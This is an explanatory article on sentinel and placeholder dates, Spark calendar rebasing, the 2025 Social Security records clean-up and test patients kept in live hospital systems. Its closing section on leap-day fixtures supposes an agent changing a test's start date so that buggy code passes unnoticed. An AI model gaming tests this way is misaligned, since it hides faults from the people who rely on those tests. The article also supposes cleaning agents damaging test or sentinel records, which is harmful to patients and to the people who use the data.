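Spark's developers call their conversion rebasing, which changes the stored number to keep the written date the same. The reader converts the stored number to a year, month and day in the hybrid calendar, then finds the number for the same year, month and day in the proleptic calendar. For the marker, −281,230 becomes 1200-01-01 and then −281,237.

The demonstration used an ORC file, and MaxGekk (2020) built the conversion into the ORC reader. For Parquet, users choose one of the three modes that Apache Spark's *Parquet Files* defines. The table applies each mode to the marker as Spark 2.4 stored it and as a program using the proleptic calendar would store it.

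| Mode | What Spark does on reading | −281,230, from Spark 2.4 | −281,237, from a proleptic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXCEPTION | Stops if a date is ambiguous | Error | Error |
| LEGACY | Rebases the number | 1200-01-01 | 1199-12-25 |
| CORRECTED | Uses the number as it is | 1200-01-08 | 1200-01-01 |

When reading, Spark uses the chosen mode only if it cannot tell which program wrote the file. Apache Spark's *INCONSISTENT_BEHAVIOR_CROSS_VERSION error class*, which contains the text of the EXCEPTION error, states that dates before 15 October 1582 "can be ambiguous" and offers both LEGACY and CORRECTED as ways to continue. For an old Spark 2.4 file, only CORRECTED loses the marker. An agent told to get a failed job running again could easily pick CORRECTED, which sounds safer, and the job would then finish normally.

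Since version 4.0, Spark by default no longer raises an error when it reads early dates. Gekk (2023), in *Set the rebase configs to the CORRECTED mode by default*, argued that Spark 2.4.5 and earlier had fallen out of broad use and that reading early dates without an error would be more convenient. The change also altered the automated tests for files from Spark 2.4.5, which carry no version label. The tests used to require an error when Spark read these files. They now require Spark to read them without one, even though a marker of 1200-01-01 in such a file comes back as 1200-01-08.

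The new default suits most users, who have no early dates or have written them with newer software. But it removes the only warning that the two organisations in the bug report would have had. Old files can outlast the program that wrote them, and both organisations had too much data to re-encode. They can still choose LEGACY, but they have to know that they need it. The *Parquet Files* page lists EXCEPTION as the default, so anyone who relies on it when running Spark 4 will wrongly expect an error.

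Even in the right mode, a search could miss the marker. To save time, Spark passes a query's condition down to the Parquet library, which can then skip parts of the file. *Rebase datetime in pushed down filters to parquet* (Gekk, July 2021) fixed a fault in this step. In LEGACY mode, Spark had converted the dates it read but not the date the user was searching for. A search for 0001-01-01 therefore looked for −719,162 in a file that held −719,164, and returned nothing.

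Rebasing is not fully reversible either. The dates from 5 to 14 October 1582 exist in the proleptic calendar but not in the hybrid one. Gekk's *Fix rebasing of not-existed dates* made Spark write all ten as 15 October in the hybrid calendar. If the disguising library assigned those ten dates to ten different customers, all ten customers would end up with the same date.

### Recording the calendar in the file

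Hive, an older system for querying large tables, had been through the same change between versions 2 and 3. Its developers stored the name of the calendar in each file's metadata, so that Hive could read it and convert the dates if necessary. In *Add storage support for ProlepticCalendar in ORC, Parquet, and Avro*, Camacho Rodríguez kept the hybrid calendar as the default for new files so that other programs could still read them until those programs were updated.

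This works only if every program fills in the entry. Apache ORC's *orc proto.proto*, which defines the structure of ORC files, makes the calendar field optional and allows the values unknown, hybrid and proleptic. Trino, another query engine, left the field empty for years. In October 2025 its developers accepted *Set Calendar type used for temporal types in ORC footer* (marcinsbd, 2025), a change that fills it in so that Hive would read dates before 1582 correctly in Trino's files.

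For files without the entry, Hive uses a setting that the user chooses. That is enough if all the unlabelled files come from the same kind of program. The two organisations had a mixture, for which the Spark report concludes that "there is no good solution". The number −281,230 is a valid date in either calendar and doesn't show which one the writing program used. LEGACY restores the marker in files from Spark 2.4 but turns it into Christmas Day 1199 in the others, while CORRECTED restores it in the others but changes it in files from Spark 2.4. Spark later let users set the mode for each read, but they still have to know which mode each file needs.

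If the organisation with the marker knows that nobody in its data has a real date around 1200, its queries can still treat both 1200-01-01 and 1200-01-08 as "unknown". The marker can also reveal which calendar a file uses, since a file that contains −281,230 thousands of times and −281,237 never almost certainly came from a program with the hybrid calendar. An agent that cleans the strange dates out of the file removes this clue. Neither method works for the disguised dates, because any number could be a legitimate code.

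The problem has persisted beyond Spark 2. In September 2024 Micah Kornfield told the developers of Iceberg, a format for managing large tables, that its specification was unclear about which calendar to use. Kornfield called the matter esoteric but noted that a few systems use 0001-01-01 to mean null, and asked whether any metadata could identify older files. Manu (2024) agreed that the specification should name the calendar, though that would not label existing files.

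Apache Impala, another query engine, has a test written to expect the wrong date. *hive2 pre gregorian date* passes only if Impala reads 4 October 1582 in an old Hive file as 14 October, and the test includes a comment that Impala reads such dates incorrectly. If an agent corrected the date in the expected results, the test would fail.

### Genuine historical dates

Early dates may also be real, in which case the right treatment depends on where they came from. Suppose an archive used Spark 2.4 to store the dates of medieval charters as the scribes wrote them. LEGACY preserves those dates, while CORRECTED moves them by about a week. An astronomer's table of medieval eclipses, calculated in the proleptic Gregorian calendar and saved without a label, needs CORRECTED, because rebasing would move each eclipse to the wrong day. Both files have the same column type and can trigger the same error,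 so applying the same setting to both would corrupt one of them.

The hybrid calendar's single changeover date matches the history of only a few countries. According to Watson's *Gregorian calendar introduction*, only Spain, Portugal, Poland-Lithuania and parts of Italy changed on 15 October 1582. NetBSD's *calendars* lists France as changing that December and Soviet Russia in February 1918. Ruby's *Julian and Gregorian Calendars* gives 14 September 1752 for most of the British empire.

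An English baptism on 10 October 1582 took place on a real day that the hybrid calendar skips. In Gekk's tests, Spark saved this date to an ORC file as 15 October. English dates from the next 170 years were recorded in the Julian calendar, but both of Spark's calendars treat them as Gregorian. Because the two versions of Spark convert each of these dates to the same number, no error or change of mode will reveal the mismatch. To interpret such a date correctly, an agent has to know which country the original record came from.

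## Unknown dates and the 150-year-olds in US Social Security records

People chose 9999-12-31 and 1200-01-01 as markers and built queries around them. Many other odd dates arose unintentionally, when someone left a field empty and a program that required a date filled one in.

### How an empty field becomes 1 January 1900

When Microsoft's SQL Server converts empty text to another type, it usually produces that type's zero value without warning: 0 for a whole number, midnight for a time of day, and 1 January 1900 for a date. Documentation for Sybase's database, from which SQL Server descends, describes the same rule for blanks.

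SQLAuthority's *Convert Empty String to NULL Date in SQL Server* demonstrates the effect by importing six text values. Two are ordinary dates, and the table shows one of them.

| Text in the file | Plain conversion | Convert, then turn 1900-01-01 into null | Turn empty text into null, then convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-10-07 | 2026-10-07 | 2026-10-07 | 2026-10-07 |
| 1900-01-01 | 1900-01-01 | null | 1900-01-01 |
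| (empty) | 1900-01-01 | null | null |
| (three spaces) | 1900-01-01 | null | null |
| (a tab) | 1900-01-01 | null | 1900-01-01 |

After a plain conversion, four of the six rows hold 1900-01-01, but only one of the four is a real date. Turning 1900-01-01 back into null deletes the real date along with the false ones. Handling the empty text before the conversion preserves the real date, provided the program also trims stray tabs. But a cleaning agent often sees the table only after the import, and if the original text is gone by then, the only repair left is the one that deletes the real date. SQL Server's TRY_CAST returns null for invalid input, but it doesn't help here because it treats empty text as valid.

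Other systems use different default dates. Unix counts seconds from the start of 1970 in UTC, so an unset timestamp stored as zero appears as 1 January 1970, or as the evening of 31 December 1969 on a computer set to Chicago time.

These defaults are disguised missing values, and how odd they look depends on the year someone reads them. A birth date of 1900-01-01 gave a believable age of 80 in 1980 but gives an impossible 126 in December 2026. A default of 1970-01-01 currently gives 56, which attracts no attention.

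An age of 126 looks like a typing error in a list of newsletter subscribers, but in a benefits system it suggests that somebody is collecting a dead person's benefits. An investigator who has only the table cannot rule that out.

US unemployment records contain impossible ages that officials created on purpose. When a criminal had claimed benefits in someone else's name, the Labor Department let states move the fraud to a "pseudo claim" with a changed birth date. Evermore (2025), of the National Academy of Social Insurance, explained that this kept a record of the fraud while separating it from the victim, who might need to claim benefits later. Fortune (2025) reported that the department's inspector general counted 4,895 claims from people over 100 between March 2020 and April 2022, and that many were pseudo claims, according to a departmental memo. In 2025, pseudo claims resurfaced as apparent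 evidence of payments to centenarians and toddlers. A data-cleaning agent that restored the victims' real birth dates would link the victims to the fraud again.

### The 150-year-olds and the COBOL default

In February 2025 Elon Musk told reporters at the White House that people aged 150 were in the Social Security records. Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that President Trump had set up in January. Trump spoke of "millions and millions of people over 100 years old" collecting benefits, as FOX 13 Seattle's *Are millions of dead people really receiving Social Security benefits?* reports. Lee Dudek, the acting head of the Social Security Administration (SSA), replied that the figures covered people with no recorded date of death, who were not necessarily receiving payments.

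By then many people had accepted a different explanation. In *COBOL, Dates, May 20, 1875, and Disinformation*, Chaney traces it to a user of the social network Threads who wrote that COBOL, an old programming language still common in government systems, replaces a missing date with one in 1875. Subtracting 1875 from 2025 gives 150. The post received more than 20,000 likes. A later post added that 20 May 1875, when diplomats signed the Metre Convention in Paris, had been the default date of an international standard. *Wired*, PolitiFact and the MSNBC presenter Rachel Maddow all repeated the story.

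Chaney, a programmer, rejects each part of this explanation. COBOL has no default date, and programmers traditionally store dates as plain digits in whatever format they choose. The 2004 edition of the ISO 8601 standard mentioned 20 May 1875, but only to tie the Gregorian calendar to a known event. It did not specify that day for missing dates, and the 2019 edition dropped the reference.

The ages don't fit either, because someone born on 20 May 1875 was still 149 in February 2025. FOX Business' *DOGE works to clean up Social Security database* reports DOGE's count for 8 March, which listed 1.3 million people as aged 150 to 159. None of them can have had that birth date. Chaney also notes that Musk's table of ages shows no spike at 150. This is weaker evidence, because the table uses ten-year bands, which could hide a small cluster at a single age.

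One reader objected that a government agency might have used 20 May 1875 as its own placeholder. COBOL would allow that, but the reader offered no document or count to support it.

Observers can invent a sentinel, as they did with the story that 20 May 1875 stood for an unknown birth date. The story was persuasive partly because real defaults such as 1900-01-01 work this way, and people who repeated it thought they were correcting a naive reading of the data. It probably appears many times in language models' training data. An agent that relied on it might replace every birth date recorded as that date with null, which would erase the real birth dates of people born that day and leave all the other 150-year-olds in place. An agent needs evidence from the system concerned before it treats a value as a sentinel.

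### What the auditors had found in 2023

A program that lists people's ages computes

*age* = (*death date*, or today if there is none) − *birth date*.

An age of 150 can therefore come from a false birth date, in which case the person may well be alive. It can also come from a missing death date, where the birth date is right but the person died long ago.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) reports that about 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier had no death date in the Numident, the agency's file of everyone who has received a Social Security number. The Census Bureau estimated that only about 86,000 people aged 100 or older lived in the United States. If alive, some 13.3 million of those in the file would have been older than the oldest known living person. The auditors thought that most had died before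 electronic death reporting began.

The agency had recorded some of the deaths elsewhere. One man, born in 1901, had two Social Security numbers, and in 1988 staff entered his death under only one of them. Another, born in 1895, died in 1956. The agency paid his widow survivor's benefits until 1973 and had his date of death in the payment record, but never copied it to Numident. An empty death date could mean that the person was alive or that nobody had entered the death in Numident, just as an empty end date in a history table can have two meanings.

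Only about 44,000 of the 18.9 million people in these records were receiving money from the agency, and many of those payments may have been correct, since some centenarians are alive. The agency has automatically stopped payments to people over 115 since September 2015, according to Fortune (2025).

The gaps did help people misuse the numbers. From 2016 to 2020, employers and self-employed people reported about $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 numbers belonging to people aged 100 or older. One number appeared on 405 wage reports. The inspector general made three recommendations, and the agency disagreed with all of them.

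| Recommendation | Records | The agency's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Use death information already in its own records | 2.5 million | Significant risk of entering incorrect deaths |
| Use Medicare and state death data | About 498,000 | It must verify Medicare reports, and it already adds state data that pass its screening |
| Develop a method for the rest | 15.8 million | It has no death information for these people, and the possible methods cost too much for little benefit |

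After an earlier audit, the agency had estimated that marking people as *presumed* dead would cost $5.5 million to $9.7 million. It also believed it would need a new regulation, and it worried that its published death data might expose living people's personal details. It suggested that other organisations could presume death from age in their own systems.

The inspector general replied that those organisations might not have accurate birth dates. The auditors agreed that presumed death dates would be wrong, but saw little risk of marking a living person dead if the person was born in the 1800s and had neither worked nor received payments for more than 50 years. That is a strong argument that these people were dead, but it doesn't establish when they died.

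### The 2025 clean-up

In March 2025 the agency began entering deaths for people listed as 120 or older. DOGE announced in May that the work had finished after 11 weeks, with about 12.3 million people marked as deceased (Nightingale, *12.3 million names listed as over the age of 120 removed*). DOGE set aside "individuals with 2+ different birth dates on file" for a later investigation. This was sensible because if a file contains both 1889 and 1989, the result of the age test depends on which date the program reads. If a file's only birth date is wrong, there is no conflicting date to signal the error.

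People ran this clean-up with ordinary batch programs, and no available account attributes any of it to an AI agent. Jeremiah Schofield, then a senior agency official, described the work in a whistleblower disclosure attached to a letter from two US senators (Blumenthal and Warren, 2026). About 15 agency executives and staff, plus a DOGE analyst, formed the core of a working group. One office screened the records for people who might be alive and for spouses who might lose survivors' benefits. Other teams then entered the deaths overnight, hundreds of thousands at a time. The disclosure gives a total of just over three million records, far below DOGE's figure, and the difference remains unexplained. Outside counts are closer to DOGE's. The Berwyn Group (2025), which sells death-data services, counted nearly 11 million additions to the public death file between 14 March and 19 April.

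*When government thinks you're dead, it upends lives* (Kornfield, Rein and Natanson, 2025) describes the rule used to select about 7.3 million of the records. Each person had a birth date after 1871 and before 1 March 1905, no earnings in the past 45 years, no change of address in the past 50, and no entry in a database of people receiving benefits. The rule gives fairly good grounds for presuming that these people are dead, but it doesn't indicate when they died.

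The agency entered dates anyway. SentiLink (2025), a company that checks identities for lenders, found more than 10 million added records with a date of death in March 2025, compared with about 35,000 in other months. Many of the dates fell on one of four Sundays. If the man who died in 1956 received one of them, his record no longer shows him as alive, but it now shows that he died at about 130. In a later batch, SentiLink (2025) also found a large spike in people who appeared to have died at age zero but were not infants, probably because their records lacked a birth date.

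An empty death date left readers of a record uncertain, but a filled-in date indicates that the person died on that day. The agency copies deaths from Numident to its Death Master File, and about 230 companies and government agencies, including all three major credit bureaus, receive the public version, according to American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks*. If the presumption of death is right, a bank can safely use the new records to check whether a customer is dead, but an actuary can't safely use them to calculate lifespans. Recording presumed deaths in a separate field would have served both.

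In April 2025, the Social Security Administration also entered death dates for more than 6,000 living immigrants at the request of the Department of Homeland Security. NCCMP (2025), which represents multiemployer pension plans, notes that no marker distinguished them from people who had died. The agency later removed the entries. When the department sent a second list, of 2.7 million people, Schofield and colleagues proposed a special code that would flag a problem with a person's Social Security number without recording the person as dead.

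### Effects on living people

A false death record can do serious harm. Kornfield and colleagues describe Richard VanMetter, a retired physicist who found out he was recorded as dead when his bank card failed as he tried to buy a $6 sandwich. The government took back his last Social Security payment and stopped his Medicare cover. This happened in February 2025, before the clean-up began, so his case is not evidence that the clean-up caused more such errors.

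Current and former officials warned that it would. One employee pointed out that staff sometimes mistyped a newborn's birth date, so a person who looks very old on file may be much younger. Under the rule for the 7.3 million, any earnings since about 1980 would protect someone whose birth year a clerk had entered as 1889 instead of 1989. The rule would be more likely to apply to someone who left the United States as a child and never worked there.

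KFF Health News' *At Social Security, These Are the Days of the Living Dead* cites an employee in Schenectady, New York, who said four living people had come to the office within a few weeks and found they were listed as dead. When a former head of the agency asked about the problem at a meeting of 200 people in Wisconsin, two said they had a friend who had been wrongly listed. These cases may have come from the clean-up, but the agency was already listing about 600 living people a month as dead by mistake.

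The working group had planned a test that could have distinguished between the two. According to the disclosure, staff proposed waiting two to four weeks after a trial batch to see whether anyone came to an office to report lost benefits. Dudek told them to start the full run immediately.

The closest thing to a measurement is in *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026), an audit released in July by the SSA's Office of the Inspector General. The SSA reported that it posted 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and had found 12,504 of them, or 0.22 per cent, to be wrong. Before the clean-up, it had put the error rate at less than a third of one per cent of 3 million reports a year, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wrongly Declared Dead* (2025). That is fewer than 10,000 errors a year, so there were more known errors in 2025, but the rate was not clearly worse.

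Neither comparison shows the effect of the clean-up alone. The 5.6 million deaths cannot include all of the 12.3 million that DOGE announced. If they include some, adding people who really had died long ago would lower the error rate without making ordinary death reports more accurate. The error count also depends on living people discovering the mistake and reporting it.

The auditors' sample came from 2020 to 2024 and cannot settle the question, but it shows why such errors are hard to trace. In 78 of 175 cases, staff had corrected a false death record without properly documenting why the agency had recorded the death or why they removed the entry, and 61 of those files lacked the required evidence record.

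## Test patients and test accounts kept in live systems

Nearly all the impossibly old people in the Social Security file were once alive, but staff at hospitals and companies deliberately create records for people who never existed. They keep these records in the live system, also called the production system, which they use for real patients and customers.

### Why a separate copy is not enough

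Most organisations test new software in a separate copy of the live system. Rogers, Blau and Krasowski (2024), in *Evaluating the utility and challenges associated with “unknown” and fictional patients*, point out that such copies cannot exactly mimic the original. A copy may lack the connections to laboratory machines, pharmacies and billing, for example, so an order that works there can still fail to reach the real laboratory. An engineer can use an invented patient in the live system to send an order through the whole chain without touching a real patient's record.

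ONC's *Patient Identification* (2016), a safety guide from the US government's office for health information technology, calls live test patients necessary for end-to-end testing. It cites a paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* by Wright, Aaron and Sittig, whose title describes testing in production as "an essential step" towards safe health care. The guide recommends that hospitals monitor their test patients carefully, display them on a different background colour, and give them names that contain numbers or several Zs, such as ZZZOrders. It advises against names like Jim Test, because a real patient could have that name.

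*Five Strategies for a Safer EHR Modernization Journey*, which concerns the US Department of Veterans Affairs, recommends that many users first test in a close copy of the live system until the serious safety faults are gone, and that a few then test in the live system itself. In *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories*, developers ran a new hospital alert invisibly in the live system for about 24 hours to check how it treated both real emergency patients and test patients before any doctor saw it. *A Standards‐Based, Cloud‐Hosted CDS System for Gonorrhea Treatment and HIV Screening* describes a site whose policy bans artificial cases in the live system, so its developers could test there only with the cases that real patients happened to present.

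Many hospitals are wary of test patients. Trinity Health, an American hospital group, warned staff in *Test patients in the TogetherCare production environment* (2023) that creating them puts real patients at risk. CHFT, an NHS hospital trust in Yorkshire, told staff that its test patients had real addresses and family doctors. Clinical teams had found them booked into clinics and on waiting lists. Vanderbilt University's medical centre forbids ordinary users to test in the live system and strongly discourages using a test patient to hold an appointment slot, according to its *Testing in eStar Production Environment* (2022).

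None of the three has abolished test patients, however. Trinity bans only "non-approved" ones, Vanderbilt lets certain technical teams create them, and the Yorkshire trust reserves them for back-office staff who test repairs. A cleaning agent in any of these hospitals could therefore find both legitimate test patients and ones that should be removed.

### The NHS convention

NHS England's *Synthetic data in live environments* sets out a national convention for test patients in the system that family doctors use to refer patients to hospitals. Hospitals request "synthetic patients" from NHS England, sign an agreement, and may use only the ones allocated to them.

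| Field | What a synthetic patient has | May the hospital change it? |
|---|---|---|
| NHS number | A number beginning 999, from a range that real patients never get | Not among the permitted changes |
| Family name | XXTESTPATIENT and some random characters, as in XXTESTPATIENT-ABDF | Only with the Test Data Manager's consent |
| Address | The Test Data Manager at NHS England | Only with the Test Data Manager's consent |
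| Family doctor | A synthetic practice | With the new practice's consent, and only briefly |
| Date of birth, gender, title | Ordinary values | Yes |

The address ensures that any appointment letter triggered by a test goes to the official in charge of test data and not to a stranger. To a cleaning agent, though, several unrelated patients living at one government office look like a data-entry fault.

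The number has to pass the same arithmetic check as a real one, or the software under test would reject it. The last digit of an NHS number is a check digit, which the NHS calculates from the other nine:

*d*₁₀ = 11 − ((10*d*₁ + 9*d*₂ + … + 2*d*₉) mod 11),

where a result of 11 becomes 0 and the NHS never issues a number whose result is 10. For 999 000 001 the sum is 245, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, so the check digit is 8. The sample number on NHS England's page, 999 123 4566, fails the check. Its first nine digits give a result of 10, so no valid number can begin with them. It works as an illustration of the format, but an agent that copied it into a test would create a patient that the software should refuse.

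The same rules forbid test *user* accounts. Everyone who opens the live system must hold a smartcard in their own name, even to look at a synthetic patient. An invented user, unlike an invented patient, could issue orders and letters, and nobody could tell from the log who had done so. An agent cleaning this system therefore needs to treat the word "test" differently in patient and user records, because a patient called XXTESTPATIENT-ABDF is probably legitimate, but a user called Test is a breach that someone should report.

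Hospitals must also remove synthetic patients from their own systems when testing ends. An agent would need to know whether a test was still running, which the patient's record does not show.

### Invented and unidentified patients in Iowa

Rogers and colleagues studied how the 866-bed University of Iowa Hospitals and Clinics uses test records. The hospital's IT department searched the live system and found 2,049 such records of three kinds.

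There were 910 *fictional patients*, records with no real person's data that staff use to test orders, alerts and note templates. Another ten were *confidential patients*, each of which combines infection tests from many people after accidents such as needle injuries, to keep the results out of individual records. The remaining 1,129 were *unknown patients*, real people who arrived without identification. Staff give them a temporary number and name them after their room, so someone in room 10 becomes "Ten, Patient".

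The three kinds of record need different treatment, although a cleaning agent could flag all three as suspicious. A confidential patient's record may well contain test results that no single person could have. The unknown patients have near-identical names and share a few standard birth dates, so they look like one person registered repeatedly, but merging them would mix the emergency care records of hundreds of people.

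The researchers also read 100 randomly chosen unknown records. Most were empty because staff had since identified the patient and merged the data into a permanent record. Three held brief notes or basic laboratory results for people the hospital never identified. When staff merge a record at Iowa, the results of slow tests that are still running, such as bacterial cultures, go to the old number. If an agent deleted the old record too early, there could be no record to receive those results.

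The standard birth dates have caused a medical error. Staff registered an unconscious woman, apparently in her thirties, with the default date of 1 January 1910. The hospital's automatic blood dispenser calculated her age as 112 and released two units of O-positive blood. Women under 50 should get O-negative, because O-positive can cause some of them to form antibodies that endanger a later pregnancy. In the period before the hospital changed its rule, two of the four unidentified women under 50 who received emergency blood got the wrong type, compared with none of the 16 identified women.

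Iowa now gives unidentified women who look younger than 50 a birth date of 1 January 2000, and all four who have needed blood since the change got the right type. The date is still false, but it puts these patients on the correct side of the dispenser's age limit. However, it is harder than the old date to recognise later as a placeholder, because many real patients were born around then.

### Ten test patients and a cleaning agent

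Suppose a hospital borrows ten synthetic patients while it installs new laboratory software. All have the Test Data Manager's address and a family name that starts with XXTESTPATIENT.

| Record | NHS number | Birth date | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 000 0018 | 1980-05-12 | Testing how the software merges two records |
| 2 | 999 000 0026 | 1980-05-12 | The same test |
| 3 | 999 000 0034 | 1962-09-30 | A blood test ordered every night, with an alarm if no result arrives |
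| 4 | 999 000 0042 | 2019-03-08 | Testing warnings about children's doses |
| 5 | 999 000 0050 | 1947-11-21 | Testing appointment letters |
| 6–10 | 999 000 0069, 0077, 0085, 0093 and 0107 | Various adults | Staff training |

The hospital then tells an agent to tidy its patient index. There is no known published case of an agent damaging test patient records this way, so the effects in the next table are inferred from the NHS rules and how hospital software behaves.

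| Agent's edit | Post | Monitoring checks | Statistics | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges all ten | Still goes to the Test Data Manager | The nightly order may disappear | Nine fewer patients and fewer apparent duplicates | No pair left to merge, and one birth date for child and adult |
| "Repairs" names and addresses | May reach a stranger | Carry on as before | Filters on the name miss all ten | Searches by name fail |
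| Deletes all ten | Stops | Raise an alarm, or check nothing | Current totals improve, but old reports no longer match | Fail, or skip the missing patients |
| Makes the numbers look real | May follow the new number to a real patient | Results may land in a real patient's record | Filters on 999 miss all ten | Searches by number fail |

Merging is the most likely of the four, because official guidance encourages hospitals to do it. ONC's 2016 guide suggests running a regular report of records with almost the same information under different names, and advises hospitals to merge the duplicates. All 45 possible pairs of the ten records share an address and the first 13 letters of the family name. The current edition, *Patient Identification* (2025), recommends fixing duplicates quickly, and its checklist no longer includes the item on test patients. An agent that relied on the checklist would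 find a reason to merge the records but no warning about test patients.

Records 1 and 2 are meant to look like duplicates. A sample agreement published by NHS England gives a Kent hospital numbers for testing how its index merges patients. In Iowa's system, merging records also cancels future appointments and any laboratory order for which staff have not yet taken the sample. A merge could therefore cancel record 3's next blood test and set off the alarm. Engineers would then look for a fault in the new laboratory software.

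If the agent repairs the address instead, it may choose a real street near the hospital. Record 5's test letters would then go to somebody's home, a risk the Yorkshire trust warned about with its own test patients. Changing XXTESTPATIENT-ABDF to an ordinary name is also dangerous because it removes the warning to doctors not to enter real orders there, and someone searching for duplicates could later merge the record with that of a real patient who has the same name.

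Deleting the test records does the least harm to outsiders, and in a few months it would be the correct step. But the hospital would have to request new ones with five working days' notice. It might not notice the loss at once, because a monitoring program that checks a list of test patients for missing results reports nothing when the list is empty.

Changing the number may be the worst edit. If the agent only replaces the leading 9 with a 4, the check digit no longer fits, because the formula detects every change to a single digit. The software will reject the number, and someone can restore the original. If the agent also recalculates the last digit, the new number passes validation and falls in a range that the NHS issues to real people, so it may already belong to someone. Test results could then enter that person's record, and a doctor might act on them.

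The convention marks each test record in several places, so the other fields can still reveal an edit to one of them. A search for patients with the XXTESTPATIENT name but no 999 number, or the reverse, would find any record in which the agent changed only one of the two.

Even a permitted difference can mislead an agent. A tester may change record 6's birth date to make the patient 17 and see what the software does just below the adult age limit. An agent that compares the hospital's copy with NHS England's original would find a mismatch and restore the adult date. The test would then run on an adult and might pass without checking the limit. These records work like the fixtures of an automated test. NHS England's *Setting up test data in our path to live environments* forbids users to update the standard patients in its separate test systems because other testers share them.

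### Leaving test patients out of reports

An analyst who overlooks test patients can also draw wrong conclusions. At Iowa, the laboratory's director briefly ranked among the hospital's most productive doctors because staff had ordered so many trial procedures in the director's name for fictional patients. According to Rogers and colleagues, fictional patients have also set off warnings about late laboratory results, and they can enter billing queues or trigger automatic reports of infectious disease to the state. The authors collected these incidents at a single hospital and did not measure how often they occur.

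The effect of test patients on a statistic depends mainly on how many real patients it includes. Suppose 12 real patients had a rare test in a year and three were positive, a rate of 25 per cent. If staff also entered a positive result for each of the ten test patients, the rate would appear to be 59 per cent (13 of 22). For a common test with 20,000 real results and the same true rate, the ten extra positives would raise the rate by less than 0.04 percentage points. Errors large enough to matter are therefore most likely in research on rare conditions and in reviews of expensive, rarely used tests.

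The remedy is to exclude the test records from the report but keep them in the database. In the English system, an analyst can require that the NHS number not begin with 999. But an unidentified emergency patient may have a null in that column, and the condition would drop that real patient too unless it allows for nulls, as with null end dates. A rule that excludes every odd-looking name would also wrongly drop Iowa's unknown patients.

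A separate field for marking test patients removes the need to guess from names and numbers. athenahealth's *Test Patients Identification* describes such a field in an American records system, and a widely used standard for exchanging health data has a similar tag. When an authorised user of the records system marks a patient as a test patient, the software leaves that patient out of all quality reports but keeps the chart available for testing. Administrators can look up changes to the account in an audit history.

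However, the software does not send orders for marked patients to outside systems. athenahealth therefore tells hospitals to set the field to "No" when they want to test whether an order reaches an outside laboratory, so the invented patient counts as real and enters the quality reports. An agent that found a patient called ZZZOrders with the field set to "No" would have good reason to change it to "Yes". That change would correct the reports but stop the test orders from reaching the laboratory.

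## Leap days and unusual time zones in test data

Faults tend to appear at the limits of a rule, so automated tests often use awkward values, just as a tester sets a synthetic patient's age to 17. Each test runs the code on a fixture and compares the result with an answer the programmer wrote in advance.

The choice of date in a fixture matters because most date code works on most dates. A function that finds the same day next year by adding one to the year is right on 1,460 of the 1,461 days in a four-year cycle. A test with a random date misses the fault more than 99.9 per cent of the time, while a test with 29 February catches it on every run.

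*It's About Time* (Tiwari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines 151 date and time bugs in open-source Python projects. Time-zone mistakes were the most common contributing factor. Programmers had often misunderstood how a library handles defaults and edge cases, and most fixes took only a few lines of code.

### The Azure outage of 29 February 2012

Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012) describes how one such fault disrupted a cloud service. Windows Azure customers ran their applications on virtual machines in Microsoft's data centres. Each virtual machine contained a "guest agent", an ordinary program with no AI. When a new machine started, its guest agent created a certificate for encrypting passwords and other secrets sent to the machine.

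The guest agent made the certificate valid for a year from midnight UTC on the current day and calculated the end date by adding one to the year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so the agent could not create the certificate, and it shut down.

Other software then treated the failure as a hardware fault. A program on the physical server waited 25 minutes for the guest agent, restarted the virtual machine and waited again. After three timeouts, it reported the server as broken. The system that managed the cluster of about 1,000 servers then moved the virtual machines to healthy servers, where they needed new certificates and failed in the same way.

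| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February, 4:00 pm | 29 February begins in UTC, and new virtual machines start to fail |
| 5:15 pm | Clusters that were installing an update reach their limit for broken servers and stop automatic repairs |
| 6:38 pm | Developers find the bug |
| 6:55 pm | Microsoft stops customers worldwide from starting, changing or stopping applications |
| 29 February, 2:47 am | A faulty repair cuts every virtual machine in seven clusters off from the network |
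| 5:23 am | Customers can manage applications again in most clusters |
| 1 March, 2:15 am | Microsoft reports all services healthy |

The disruption lasted 34 hours and 15 minutes, and the leap day accounts for only part of that time. Most applications that ran on several virtual machines stayed available during the first phase. Before rolling out the faulty repair, engineers tried it on one server, where the virtual machines started and appeared healthy, but they did not check whether those machines could reach the network. Microsoft gave all customers of the affected services a 33 per cent credit for the month.

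A test that set the clock to 29 February and requested a certificate would have exposed the original bug, and Microsoft promised better testing for time-related faults. The outage indicates how useful a leap-day fixture can be. It is not an example of someone damaging one, since Microsoft's account does not suggest that anyone had removed such a test.

### Moving a leap day by one day

In one example, a one-year subscription starts on 29 February 2024. Under the company's terms, a subscription whose renewal date does not exist renews on the last day of that month, so the test expects 28 February 2025. The table shows how four versions of the code perform on this test, and on the same test after an agent has changed the start date to 28 February.

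| How the code finds the renewal date | Start 2024-02-29 | Start 2024-02-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds one to the year, and uses the last day of the month if the date does not exist | 2025-02-28, passes | 2025-02-28, passes |
| Adds one to the year without checking | Error, fails | 2025-02-28, passes |
| Adds one to the year, and moves on to 1 March if the date does not exist | 2025-03-01, fails | 2025-02-28, passes |
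| Adds 365 days | 2025-02-28, passes | 2025-02-27, fails |

Only the first version follows the company's terms. The version with the Azure bug and the version that rolls over to 1 March, as JavaScript's built-in dates do, both fail the original test but pass the edited one.

The loss can be written precisely. Let *C* be the correct code and *x* the fixture. The test can detect the faulty versions in the set

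*D*(*x*) = {*F* : *F*(*x*) ≠ *C*(*x*)}.

After the fixture changes from *x* to *x*′, the test no longer detects the faults that are in *D*(*x*) but not in *D*(*x*′). If *C*(*x*′) still equals the expected answer, the test passes and no failure reveals the loss. That happens here because the month-end rule gives both start dates the same renewal date, so the agent can change a single digit without having to change anything else in the test.

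Most careless edits to this fixture would be easier to notice. If an agent changed the year to 2023, the start date would not exist and the test would stop with an error. If it changed the start to 1 March 2024, correct code would return 1 March 2025 and the test would fail. A failed test usually blocks the release until somebody looks at it.

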